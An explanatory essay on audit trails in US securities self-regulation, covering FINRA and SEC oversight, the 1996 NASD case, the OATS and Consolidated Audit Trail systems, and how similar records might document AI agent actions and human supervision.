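# Audit trails in self-regulation, from trade reporting to AI agent logs

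## What self-regulators do and why they require records

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-run or industry-funded body that writes rules for its members and disciplines those who break them. In US securities markets, SROs work under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), a request for public comment on how regulators collect trading records, lists 26 stock and options exchanges as SROs, along with one association of brokerage firms, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

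FINRA describes itself in its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) as a private, not-for-profit membership organization that is not part of the government. Most of its money comes from fees. In 2025 it had 3,184 member firms with 639,723 registered representatives, according to *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) by Sokobin, FINRA's chief economist. Registered representatives are the people FINRA registers to deal in securities for its member firms.

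The industry shares control of FINRA with public members. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 22 to 25 board seats, with one for the chief executive, ten for the industry and the rest for the public. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo safeguards dating from a 1996 SEC case against FINRA's predecessor.

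### The duty to enforce

US securities law gives an industry much less freedom in policing itself than the term "self-regulation" suggests. Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, codified as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, requires every self-regulatory organization (SRO) to obey the securities laws and its own rules. An exchange or an association like FINRA must also enforce both against its members and the people who work for them, "absent reasonable justification or excuse". Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, a brokers' association cannot register unless the SEC determines that it has the capacity to enforce compliance.

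An SRO that wants to change a rule files the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. The SEC can extend this period by another 45 days. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the change as approved. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing. The SEC can also amend an SRO's rules on its own initiative. Rule filings are routine. In June 2026, for example, FINRA (2026) reported that its board had approved a batch of proposals for filing with the SEC, including one on remote inspections.

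The SRO must also notify the regulator of each final disciplinary sanction, and the sanctioned person has thirty days to ask for a review. The reviewing agency must set the sanction aside unless it finds that the person did what the SRO said, that the conduct broke the rules, and that the SRO applied those rules consistently with the Act's purposes.

If an SRO fails without a reasonable excuse to enforce the rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. The SEC can also remove an individual officer or director who failed to enforce the rules. An SRO therefore needs evidence to prove what a member did, and it may also need evidence to prove to the SEC that it looked for violations.

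### Why an enforcer that was not there wants records

FINRA cannot put an observer beside each of 639,723 people, and watching them would not help much anyway, since most trading now happens electronically, at high speed and across many venues. Victims often cannot detect misconduct either. A customer whose broker delayed an order sees a price on a confirmation slip and has no way to know that a better one was available four minutes earlier. The broker does know, but has a strong incentive not to tell anyone.

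Self-regulators therefore require firms to make records as events happen, before anybody suspects wrongdoing. An account that a broker writes after a complaint arrives is a defence of the broker's conduct. A time stamp recorded when the order came in is harder to slant, because whoever made it did not yet know which orders would matter.

For several decades the SEC and the SROs got much of their information by sending brokers questionnaires, known as "blue sheets" after the colour of the paper. They moved these requests and responses onto computers in the late 1980s, but they still needed a reason to ask. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events from which someone who was not there can reconstruct what happened. When firms submit these records routinely, the regulator can search them without waiting for a complaint. The largest example is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the central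 database of orders, quotes and trades in US stocks and listed options. FINRA says it analyzes billions of market events a day.

### Four jobs for one record

According to the SEC, regulators use audit trails for surveillance, investigations, enforcement and the reconstruction of market events. For these activities, they need records to reconstruct events, detect patterns, identify the people responsible and prove cases. A record that serves one of these four purposes well can be useless for another.

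A customer phones a broker at 10:00 and orders 500 shares at the market price, which is then $20.00. The broker sends the order to an exchange at 10:04. By then the price is $20.30, and the customer pays $150 more than an immediate purchase would have cost.

*Rebuilding the event* requires three timestamps (when the customer gave the order, when the broker passed it on, and when the exchange filled it) and the market price at each. The timestamps come from different firms' systems, so the clocks have to agree. The records also need a common identifier, or nobody can tell that the order the exchange filled at 10:04 is the one the customer placed at 10:00. If the broker logs only what it sends to the exchange, the records won't show the delay and the trade will look ordinary.

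One slow order proves little, since the broker may have been on another call. *Detecting a pattern* means comparing this order with thousands of others, which requires every firm to record the same fields in the same format. It also requires records that nobody would have thought to pull for this one complaint, above all the firm's purchases for its own account. Suppose the broker delayed 60 orders in a year, and the firm bought the same stock for itself during 55 of those delays. That would be far more suspicious than 60 delays scattered at random, but no single customer's file would show it.

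The firm is the member of the SRO, but an individual let the order wait. *Naming a responsible person* requires an identifier unique to that person and a record of their role at the time. If five people on the desk share a login, a record accurate to the millisecond may still not show which of them handled the order. A supervisor may also have been responsible for noticing the delay.

*Proving a case* is the most demanding task, because someone is now contesting the record. If the broker says the customer asked to wait for a dip, the SRO needs a record of what the instruction said as well as when it was given. The broker may also say that the 10:00 entry is wrong. The SEC may then review any sanction, and the law allows its hearing to consist solely of the record from the SRO's proceeding and argument about that record, so gaps in it can cause the SRO to lose the case.

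Much of the dispute will be over two properties, integrity and completeness. A record has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if it includes every event it should. If a broker changes a recorded time from 10:00 to 10:03 that evening, the record loses its integrity. If the broker never writes down a phone call that belongs in the record, the record is incomplete even if every entry is unaltered. A record can have both properties and still contain false entries, as it would if the broker had written 10:03 in the first place.

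### Agents and their logs

People outside finance have become interested in this system. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies had based their plan on FINRA and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would reportedly write the rules for pre-release model tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors get certified. It is not yet known how the body would enforce any of this.

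That plan has no equivalent of the SEC, which can punish FINRA for failing to enforce its rules. The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and they now intend to go ahead without the government. The quality of the evidence would therefore matter more, since outsiders would have little else to judge the body by.

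Such a body would have to police, among other things, the behaviour of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting through software tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, identify the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. An agent directly affects its surroundings and the systems it connects to. Their ten principles for managing the risks include auditability, traceable identity and human oversight.

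Brokerage firms that belong to FINRA have begun to explore AI agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes the kinds they are exploring, including agents that write software, look for market manipulation, or devise trading strategies and execute the trades.

The language model in an AI agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as a stock symbol and a number of shares. Separate software, called the harness, runs the agent. It reads the tool call, passes it to the tool, and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The harness usually also writes the agent log, a time-ordered record of what the agent received, requested and got back.

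Here is an invented log of an agent at a brokerage, in five lines:

```
10:00:00  task         user=chen   buy 500 XYZ for account 4417
10:00:03  tool_call    agent=A7    get_price(XYZ)
10:00:04  tool_result  get_price   20.00
10:00:06  approval     user=chen   place_order(buy, 500, XYZ, 4417)  yes
10:00:07  tool_call    agent=A7    place_order(buy, 500, XYZ, 4417)
```

This log is rather good for reconstructing the event, and better than many human brokers' notes. It records the instruction, the price the agent looked up and the second at which the agent requested the order. It does not show that the exchange filled the order, which would take a result line or the exchange's own record. Whether a regulator should believe a log that the audited firm's own software wrote is a separate problem.

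FINRA has so far offered its members suggestions about AI agent logs but no special rule. *GenAI*, its 2026 guidance page, warns that agents may act without human approval and that long chains of automated reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms might store logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and consider how to track what agents do. FINRA's existing rules apply regardless of the technology. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a "reasonably designed supervisory system" that fits its business.

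### Supervision, approval and sign-off

The fourth line of the log records an approval, which is a person's recorded yes to a specific action or batch of actions. A sign-off is a recorded statement that a person has reviewed something, such as a manager's initials on a list of yesterday's orders. Supervision requires more than either, because the reviewer must have the information, time and authority to stop or change an action.

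Chen approved the order two seconds after the price came in. That may be enough time for an order Chen had requested six seconds earlier, but it would not be enough for a batch of forty orders that the agent had put together by itself. The log also doesn't show what was on Chen's screen. The harness may have displayed the price and the account, or just a button. Nor does the log show what would have happened if Chen had refused. Chen may have had full authority to cancel, or may have had a manager who complained whenever the queue backed up.

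Supervision can also happen without leaving a record. A supervisor may watch an agent all morning, understand what it is doing and find nothing to stop, without creating a single log entry. A regulator who counts approvals would rate that supervisor below a colleague who approves four hundred requests without reading them.

Financial regulators already face a version of this problem, because Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise and examiners have to judge whether they do. But in the case of the delayed order, the central facts are timed events. Once the SRO has established that the order arrived at 10:00 and left at 10:04, it has established the delay, whatever the broker was thinking. Like a trade record, an agent log can show conduct, but to satisfy a self-regulator that humans were in charge, it would also have to show that a person supervised. That depends on what the person knew, how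 long they had and whether they could have said no. The harness can't record any of this directly. It can record what it displayed, how long the display stayed open and which answers it would have accepted, and a regulator would have to infer the rest.

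## The 1996 Nasdaq case and the first order audit trail

U.S. stockbrokers first had to send a self-regulator the history of each order because the self-regulator had neglected its duties. It was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the firms that traded on it. On August 8, 1996, the SEC reported that the NASD had failed to enforce the securities laws and its own rules. In a settlement the same day, the NASD agreed to build an audit trail of orders.

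Nasdaq had no trading floor. Firms called market makers each used a shared electronic system to post a bid, the price at which they would buy a stock, and an ask, the price at which they would sell it. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the inside spread. Small investors usually paid it, since they bought at the ask and sold at the bid. Stocks priced at $10 or more moved in eighths of a dollar, so the inside spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents. The average stock had eleven market makers, and competition among them should have narrowed many spreads to that minimum.

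### The missing odd eighths

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared the fractions in the best bids and asks for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks of 1991 with those for 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges. In 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, quotes ending in one, three, five or seven eighths hardly ever appeared. If every bid and ask ends in an even eighth, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight back would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a one-eighth spread.

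Eisenbeiss (2002) restates the study's figures in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*. Odd eighths made up fewer than 16% of the Nasdaq quotes, compared with more than 40% on the two exchanges. When dealers in the 70 stocks did post an odd eighth, the quote lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted 20 to 35 minutes.

Christie and Schultz tested trading activity and other ordinary explanations, and none fitted. They suspected a tacit agreement among dealers but said they had no conclusive proof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (May 26, 1994). The NASD's chief operating officer did not dispute the 25-cent spreads but called the study "slanderous". *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reported that on May 27, the day after the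 story ran, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

The SEC had better evidence than the professors. Its staff analyzed more than 18 million quote updates, each labeled with the dealer's identity, and listened to thousands of hours of tapes from traders' telephone lines. Traders testified that they followed a convention: if dealers' own bid and ask for a stock were at least 75 cents apart, they quoted it only in even eighths. More than 80% of some 3,200 stocks fit this pattern. The SEC also obtained the same dealers' prices from Instinet, a private trading system closed to individual investors. There the dealers used odd eighths as often as even ones for the same stocks that they quoted in even eighths on Nasdaq, a difference that a general liking for round numbers would not explain.

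Economists still disagreed about whether the convention raised costs. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 stocks that had left Nasdaq for other exchanges and found that spreads fell more on those that dealers had quoted in even eighths. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the test on a larger sample and traced the difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, and Benston had once reviewed the original studies for the NASD. Even Benston accepts that some market makers apparently tried to fix prices, and the tapes captured such attempts. The SEC didn't have to prove a conspiracy to make its case against the NASD, only that the NASD knew of the warning signs and did not investigate.

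### Refused orders and late reports

A market maker had to honour its posted price when an order arrived. Many did not, and some refused to trade to punish firms they disliked. Traders called such refusals "backing away", and the NASD acted on them only if the injured party filed a written complaint. In 1994 brokers filed several thousand complaints. According to the SEC, the NASD committee that reviewed them excluded the large majority, using criteria that contradicted the rule it was supposed to apply.

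Dealers also had 90 seconds to report each trade, and had to mark any report that came later. They marked at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades as late between February and December 1994, about forty times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. Faulty systems caused some of the late reports, but others were deliberate. On June 22, 1994, three dealers passed 20,000 shares of PXRE from one customer to another. The third dealer did not want its customer to see the true sequence of trades, so it asked for the other reports to be held back.

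| Trade in 20,000 PXRE shares | Price | Approximate time of trade | Time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sells to dealer 1 | $24 1/2 | 12:15 | 12:25:01 |
| Dealer 1 sells to dealer 2 | $24 9/16 | 12:18 | 12:28:00 |
| Dealer 2 sells to dealer 3 | $24 19/32 | 12:23 | 1:26:12 |
| Dealer 3 sells to its customer | $24 11/16 | 12:24 | 12:24:51 |

Anyone following the published reports would have seen the last trade first. The dealers marked none of the three late reports as late, so a regulator who looked only at marked reports would have missed all of them.

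### How the NASD checked

NASD examiners visited firms and checked the times of trade reports against small samples of order tickets, which clerks had time-stamped by hand. The SEC found the samples too small to reveal a pattern at any one firm. The procedure also flagged only trades reported more than two minutes late, although the rule required reports within 90 seconds. Many tickets showed the wrong time or no time, and some firms could not produce their tickets.

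SEC staff used data that the NASD already held. When two dealers traded, one reported the trade and the other confirmed it, and the system recorded both times. A trade cannot be confirmed before it happens, so a report that came more than 90 seconds after the confirmation was late, whether or not the dealer had marked it as late. The staff checked a sample covering roughly a fifth of all trades in Nasdaq's top tier of stocks and found that about 6.7% of the reports were late and unmarked. The figure was 4.6% for trades of 501 to 1,000 shares and 11.7% for trades of 10,000 shares or more. Large trades move prices more, so dealers gained more by hiding them for a while. Random computer faults would be unlikely to affect large trades more often, though the pattern does not prove intent in any single case.

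The NASD ran no automated report to find unmarked late trades. It did periodically produce a list of the marked ones, but did not review it regularly. The SEC published these counts of the cases that the NASD brought:

| Type of case | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade reporting | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Backing away | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Excess spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |

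The cases are formal disciplinary actions against firms that belonged to both the New York Stock Exchange and the NASD, a group that includes the industry's larger firms. They exclude informal warnings and actions against firms that belonged only to the NASD. The excess spread cases concern a rule that barred firms from quoting a much wider spread than their rivals.

The NASD did catch some late reporting, but it rarely fined firms for it, and the fines were often small. In a broader count in the appendix, the SEC found that 367 trade-reporting cases ended in a sanction between July 1990 and June 1994. The NASD imposed a fine in only 34 of them and sent letters in the rest. Twenty of the fines were $500 or less, though the NASD's own guidelines set a minimum of $1,000.

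### Missing records or missing will

One reading of the case is that the NASD lacked the records to do better. The last pages of the SEC's appendix support this. The SEC's own investigators had "significant difficulties" reconstructing what had happened in the market, because order tickets were often unavailable, time stamps were unreliable (one firm's had no seconds), and firms documented telephone orders badly. Poor records matter most for the rule that dealers must honour their quotes. A dealer breaks that rule only if the order arrives while the quote still stands, and the rule excuses a dealer who has just changed the quote or is in the middle of another trade. Without a reliable arrival time, nobody can establish whether the dealer broke the rule. The SEC concluded that examiners working from paper could not enforce such rules efficiently when hundreds of millions of shares changed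 hands each day.

But the NASD had the data that exposed the late reports, so missing tickets do not explain its failure to act on them. Nor do they explain its failure to act on the pricing convention, which members of its Trading Committee, most of them market makers, discussed at a meeting in June 1990. One member called the convention an "ethic", and the committee left the matter to a traders' association. Two years later a senior NASD executive wrote a memo to its top management, noting the absence of odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. The SEC found that the NASD still did not investigate.

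Dealers could influence how the NASD enforced its rules because market-making firms supplied most of the members of its disciplinary committees. NASD staff needed permission from a district committee to bring a case, and the same committee then decided the outcome. The staff could enforce rules vigorously when dealers wanted them to. For example, they ran special examinations of brokers who made heavy use of Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, which market makers resented, and the NASD directory listed a telephone number for reporting violations of that system's rules.

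In one incident on the tapes, a trader told an NASD surveillance supervisor about a trade made during a trading halt, when trading was forbidden. The supervisor advised changing the reported time so that the trade would appear to have happened before the halt. A more detailed audit trail would not have helped, because the entry would still have been false.

The NASD said in its defence that the flood of complaints in 1994 had tied up its staff. The SEC replied that this did not explain the earlier years. The later drop in late reporting also counts against the NASD. Once the SEC had begun its investigation and the NASD was paying attention, marked late reports fell to 1.9% of trades in the first seven months of 1995, and unmarked ones in the sample fell to 5.4%, before anyone had built a new audit trail. Some of the improvement came from dealers fixing their systems, so this is not a clean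 test, but it suggests that attention alone could reduce late reporting considerably.

Both readings are right about some of the rules. The NASD needed better records to judge refused orders, but on late reports and spreads it lacked the will to use the records it had. The lack of will was the more serious problem, because a committee that threw out thousands of complaints by misapplying the rule could have thrown out better-documented complaints too. Records do not fix a captured enforcer, meaning one that serves the firms it is supposed to police, but they can help an outsider catch it. Here the outsider was the SEC, which could demand the data and the tapes and then punish the NASD.

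### The settlement and the order trail

The settlement dealt with both problems. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. Instead of paying a fine, it committed to spend $100 million over five years, on top of its 1995 spending, on surveillance, examinations and enforcement (SEC, 1996). It also agreed to put more public representatives on its boards, shield its staff from members' commercial interests, and have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary cases. The district committees lost their power to block a case before it began.

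The audit trail had to be an accurate, time-sequenced record that followed each order from receipt to execution. The NASD proposed rules for this Order Audit Trail System (OATS) the next year, and the SEC published them for comment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1997). Firms recorded the time and terms of each order, such as the stock, the number of shares and any price limit. They also recorded each time they passed the order to another firm, changed it, cancelled it or filled it. They sent these records to the NASD electronically, with identifiers that linked the steps of each order.

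Suppose the broker who took the customer's call at 10:00 did nothing until 10:04, then sent the order to a Nasdaq market maker. Under the old method, an examiner would have had to visit the firm, pick that ticket out of thousands and hope that someone had stamped it properly. With OATS, the examiner could calculate the delay from the reported times without leaving the office, and a computer could do the same for every order that day. The computer could also check whether the firm had bought the stock for itself during the delay. If the market maker refused the order, the examiner could look up the price it was displaying when the order arrived.

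The Order Audit Trail System (OATS) still depended on what firms chose to enter, and regulators later fined some of them for bad data. It also recorded orders but not conversations, so it had no equivalent of the tapes that explained why odd-eighth quotes were missing.

Four years after the Nasdaq settlement, the SEC brought a similar case against a group of options exchanges, including the American Stock Exchange, in *Certain Activities of Options Exchanges* (2000). The exchanges, which were also SROs, had failed to enforce rules on trade reporting and on harassment of members who tried to compete. The SEC had discovered this through routine inspections, before any common audit trail for options existed. The exchanges agreed to build one, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System, which recorded quotations as well as orders and trades and later covered more exchanges. Investment Executive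 reported that they would spend $77 million in 2000 and 2001 on this and other improvements.

OATS began with stocks listed on Nasdaq, then added shares that trade outside the exchanges, and by 2011 covered all exchange-listed US stocks. FINRA supplemented it with data from other exchanges it did regulatory work for. But stocks and options remained in separate systems, and the SEC describes combining the various sources as slow and prone to error. FINRA retired OATS on September 1, 2021, once it was satisfied that its members were reporting properly to the successor, the CAT.

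## How the Consolidated Audit Trail rebuilds an order

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. Regulators had no single record of the orders behind this "flash crash". FINRA's order trail, OATS, did not yet cover all listed stocks, the New York Stock Exchange had its own trail, and a third covered options. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their joint findings on September 30, almost five months later. They also had to interview traders and work out causes, so the scattered data was only part of the reason for the delay.

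The SEC noted in 2016 that some of the regulators' data sources also lacked common identifiers, so staff had to match records across them by hand.

The SEC proposed a remedy, Rule 613, twenty days after the crash and adopted it in July 2012. The rule left the design to the SROs, which had to write a joint plan for a central audit trail that met minimum requirements, including some for clocks and time stamps. The SROs objected to parts of the rule, and in February 2015 they filed a revised plan that assumed they would get the exemptions they had requested (SEC, 2016). The SEC approved the plan in November 2016, brokers joined in five phases, and the SROs declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

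Even the finished CAT would not hold all the data needed to explain that afternoon, because it does not cover futures. According to the joint findings, one fund company's sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts played a large role.

### What firms report, and when

Like OATS, the CAT collects a separate record of each event in an order's life, such as when a broker receives the order or routes it (passes it on). Brokers also report how they allocate the shares to accounts. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) contains more than 400 pages of instructions for brokers, and exchanges follow a separate set.

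When a broker sends an order to an exchange, the broker reports the instructions it sent and the exchange reports the instructions it received, so regulators can check each record against the other. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, has urged the SEC to end this "duplicative reporting", and the SEC has asked for comments on the idea. One-sided reporting would be cheaper, but if only the exchange reported, regulators would not know when the broker sent the order, and they would lose a way to notice that either party had left something out.

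Some events have only one reporter. If one broker rejects an order from another, only the sender files a record, and it flags the route as rejected. A broker could in principle report a rejected route for an order it never sent, and the CAT would have no second record to check the report against.

Firms do not have to report in real time. A broker's trading day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m. Eastern Time, and its reports are due at 8 a.m. on the next trading day. For an order placed on the morning of Tuesday, December 1, 2026, the timetable is:

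| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, December 2, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges finish reporting |
| Wednesday, December 2, noon | Brokers and exchanges learn of errors, including records that do not link |
| Thursday, December 3, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the raw, unlinked data |
| Friday, December 4, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges finish their corrections |
| Wednesday, December 9, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the corrected, linked data |

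FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the system, checks the reports in stages. It first confirms that each file is readable and comes from an authorized submitter. Then it looks for missing or invalid values in each record. Brokers normally get these results within hours, so those that file early can fix many mistakes before the first deadline. The last stage, linking, compares records from different firms, so it has to wait until everyone has filed.

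Until the Friday deadline, brokers can also correct or delete records that passed every check. The version regulators receive the following Wednesday may therefore differ from what a broker first reported.

### Joining eleven records

Suppose that on that Tuesday a customer asks a broker, Alder, to buy 500 shares of XYZ for no more than $20.00 each. Alder routes the order to a second broker, Birch, which routes it to an exchange. The exchange fills 200 shares. Half a minute later the customer cancels the rest. In a simplified form, the three companies would file these records:

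| No. | Reporter | Event | Time | Own order ID | Routed order ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | New order, 500 shares | 10:00:00.000 | A-17 | |
| 2 | Alder | Order route, to Birch | 10:00:00.120 | A-17 | R-88 |
| 3 | Birch | Order accepted | 10:00:00.135 | B-42 | R-88 |
| 4 | Birch | Order route, to exchange | 10:00:00.150 | B-42 | R-203 |
| 5 | Exchange | Order accepted | 10:00:00.152 | X-9 | R-203 |
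| 6 | Exchange | Trade, 200 shares | 10:00:02.400 | X-9 | |
| 7 | Alder | Route cancelled | 10:00:30.010 | A-17 | R-88 |
| 8 | Birch | Route cancelled | 10:00:30.030 | B-42 | R-203 |
| 9 | Exchange | Order cancelled, 300 shares | 10:00:30.032 | X-9 | |
| 10 | Birch | Order cancelled, 300 shares | 10:00:30.040 | B-42 | |
| 11 | Alder | Order cancelled, 300 shares | 10:00:30.055 | A-17 | |

No single identifier appears in every record in the table. Alder and the exchange never see each other's order IDs, A-17 and X-9. But each company's own order ID links its records together, and the routed order ID sent with each routed order links the sender's records to the receiver's. FINRA CAT can therefore follow the order from A-17 to R-88, B-42, R-203 and finally X-9. The plan calls this a "daisy chain". Once the chain is complete, all eleven records get a common number, the CAT-Order-ID, and a regulator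 who starts from the trade of 200 shares can look up the customer's order behind it.

The log of agent A7, which requested 500 shares of XYZ on Chen's behalf, contained no identifier like R-203, so a regulator could match its last line to an exchange's record only by time, stock and size, much as staff had to do before the CAT.

An ID such as A-17 is not unique by itself, since another broker may well use the same one. FINRA CAT therefore matches combinations of fields, called linkage keys. Within a firm, the key consists of the order's date, the firm, the stock and the order ID. Between a broker and an exchange it has six fields. Here is the key that should join records 4 and 5, after Birch's software has swapped two digits:

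| Field | Birch's record 4 | Exchange's record 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 456:BRCH | BRCH |
| Destination | EXCH | EXCH |
| Date | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| Stock | XYZ | XYZ |
| Session (the connection used) | sess-01 | sess-01 |
| Routed order ID | R-230 | R-203 |

The sender fields match despite their different formats, because brokers put their registration number before the name the exchange uses for them. The last row does not match, so the chain splits in two. One piece contains the customer's order, which went to an exchange and had 300 shares cancelled, with no record of how the customer got the other 200. The other contains an order from Birch that traded 200 shares, with no customer linked to it. An investigator who started from the trade could trace it to Birch but not to the customer.

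Each record looks fine on its own, so the earlier checks would not catch the swap. At noon on Wednesday, Birch would learn that its route had not linked and that the exchange had filed an unlinked record naming Birch. Birch would then have until Friday morning to correct the number.

A key also fails if a firm uses it twice. If Birch gave two XYZ orders the ID R-203 on the same day over the same connection, none of the records with that key would link. When a firm duplicates the key for its own orders, FINRA CAT rejects every event that carries it. FINRA CAT could instead use times and sizes to guess which records belong together, but a wrong guess might attribute one customer's order to another. A regulator would have no reason to doubt that link, whereas a missing link is noticeable.

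Many errors in keys have mundane causes. Some exchanges' systems strip spaces or special characters from order IDs, but the broker's report must still match what the exchange received. A broker with several names must agree with its trading partner on which one both will use. The fields also change when exchanges replace their software, so brokers need a separate guide, the CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping between CAT and Exchanges/Display-Only Facility* (2026), which had reached version 2.20 by August 2026. Earlier revisions covered changes such as a new order-entry protocol at Nasdaq and the move of New York Stock Exchange options markets to another trading platform.

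### More data and less linking

The 2016 plan projected about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, according to the SEC. Options account for much of the growth in market data. On a median day, the options markets' public feed carried 8.8 billion quotes in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

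To save money, the SEC has let the SROs do less processing of this data. Since December 2024, FINRA CAT has not had to link options market makers' quotes, though it still checks each record for invalid values. It also used to give all other orders a provisional CAT-Order-ID by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade, so that regulators could follow orders before firms had finished their corrections. In September 2025, the SEC said it no longer had to do this routinely.

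In an order of March 27, 2026, the SEC (2026) wrote that change into the plan and moved the deadline for the final linked data from the fifth trading day to the sixth. The order also allows options market makers' quotes to be deleted after six months and all other CAT data after three years, with some working files deleted even sooner.

Regulators can still request provisional links for a particular day. They would generally receive the links within 14 hours, at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $12,000 per request. The SROs said they did not need provisional links themselves and proposed letting only senior SEC officials request them. The SEC rejected that limit and let the SROs' regulatory staff request them too.

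The change saves only an estimated $2 million to $3 million a year, but it probably hinders regulators little in ordinary cases. Fraud investigations take months, and OATS data did not become available until the eighth day. After a market crash, however, regulators may want answers before trading opens the next morning. They could not get linked data that soon under the old timetable either, but they now wait somewhat longer for it.

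### Which event came first

FINRA CAT links records by their identifiers and ignores their times, so a wrong clock cannot break a chain. If Alder's clock ran 40 milliseconds fast, record 2 would show that Alder sent the order 25 milliseconds after Birch accepted it. R-88 would still join the two records, and an analyst would know which event came first because Birch could not have accepted the order before Alder sent it.

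Identifiers don't show which of two orders came first when the orders belong to different chains. That has to be worked out from the recorded times, so the clocks must be accurate. Suppose Birch also bought 1,000 shares of XYZ for itself, and its record gives the time as 10:00:00.105. If that time is right, Birch bought the shares 30 milliseconds before it accepted the customer's order and could not have been taking advantage of that order. If the time is wrong and Birch bought them just after accepting the order, it may have traded ahead of its customer.

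The plan requires brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the time maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If Birch's two trading systems have separate clocks, one could be 50 milliseconds fast and the other 50 milliseconds slow, and both would comply. A regulator can then be sure of the sequence only when the recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. Birch's are 30 milliseconds apart, so CAT data alone can't establish whether Birch broke the rules. Better records of the clocks' accuracy might settle the question, as might a pattern across many such purchases.

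Brokers must report electronic events to the millisecond and may have to report them as finely as the nanosecond, but finer timestamps don't correct a clock that is 50 milliseconds off. If all of the events of 2024 had fallen within regular trading hours, the CAT would have received about 1.3 million of them every 50 milliseconds. The exchanges' clocks have a much tighter tolerance of 100 microseconds, so regulators can put events at different exchanges in order far more reliably than events at different brokers.

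For manual events, such as an order by telephone, the tolerance is one second, and brokers may report the time to the nearest second. They must also report, to the millisecond, when someone entered the order into a computer. A broker who took a call at 10:00:00 and typed the order in at 10:04:12.350 would report both times, and anyone who looked could see the four-minute delay. But the broker supplies the time of the call, and only the entry time comes from a machine.

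### Orders that never became trades

Trade records leave out unfilled orders, which some kinds of manipulation depend on. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they can trade. Suppose XYZ is trading at $20.00, and a trader wants to sell 500 shares for a little more. Using two brokers, the trader places orders on three exchanges to buy 20,000 shares at slightly lower prices. Other people see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The trader sells the 500 shares at $20.05 and cancels all the buy orders within a second.

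The trade records show only a sale of 500 shares at $20.05. Regulators still use the electronic successor to the old "blue sheets", but it covers only completed trades. Each exchange has a record of the buy orders it received, perhaps 7,000 shares' worth, which might not stand out on a busy day. The SEC describes the CAT as the only source that gives regulators orders from across the markets, and says they use its records of orders and cancellations to investigate spoofing. With the linked data, an investigator can follow all the buy orders from the brokers to the exchanges and see that the trader cancelled them just after the sale. The investigator also needs a way to tell that both brokers were serving the same customer.

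None of this proves intent. Market makers cancel orders all day as prices move, and the trader could say that the higher price had made buying less attractive. That explanation would be plausible for one episode, but much harder to believe if the large orders had been cancelled just after the small one filled on 200 occasions and had almost never traded. Investigators may still want messages or testimony about what the trader was trying to do. They also have less evidence if the suspect is an options market maker, because FINRA CAT no longer links their quotes and may delete them after six months.

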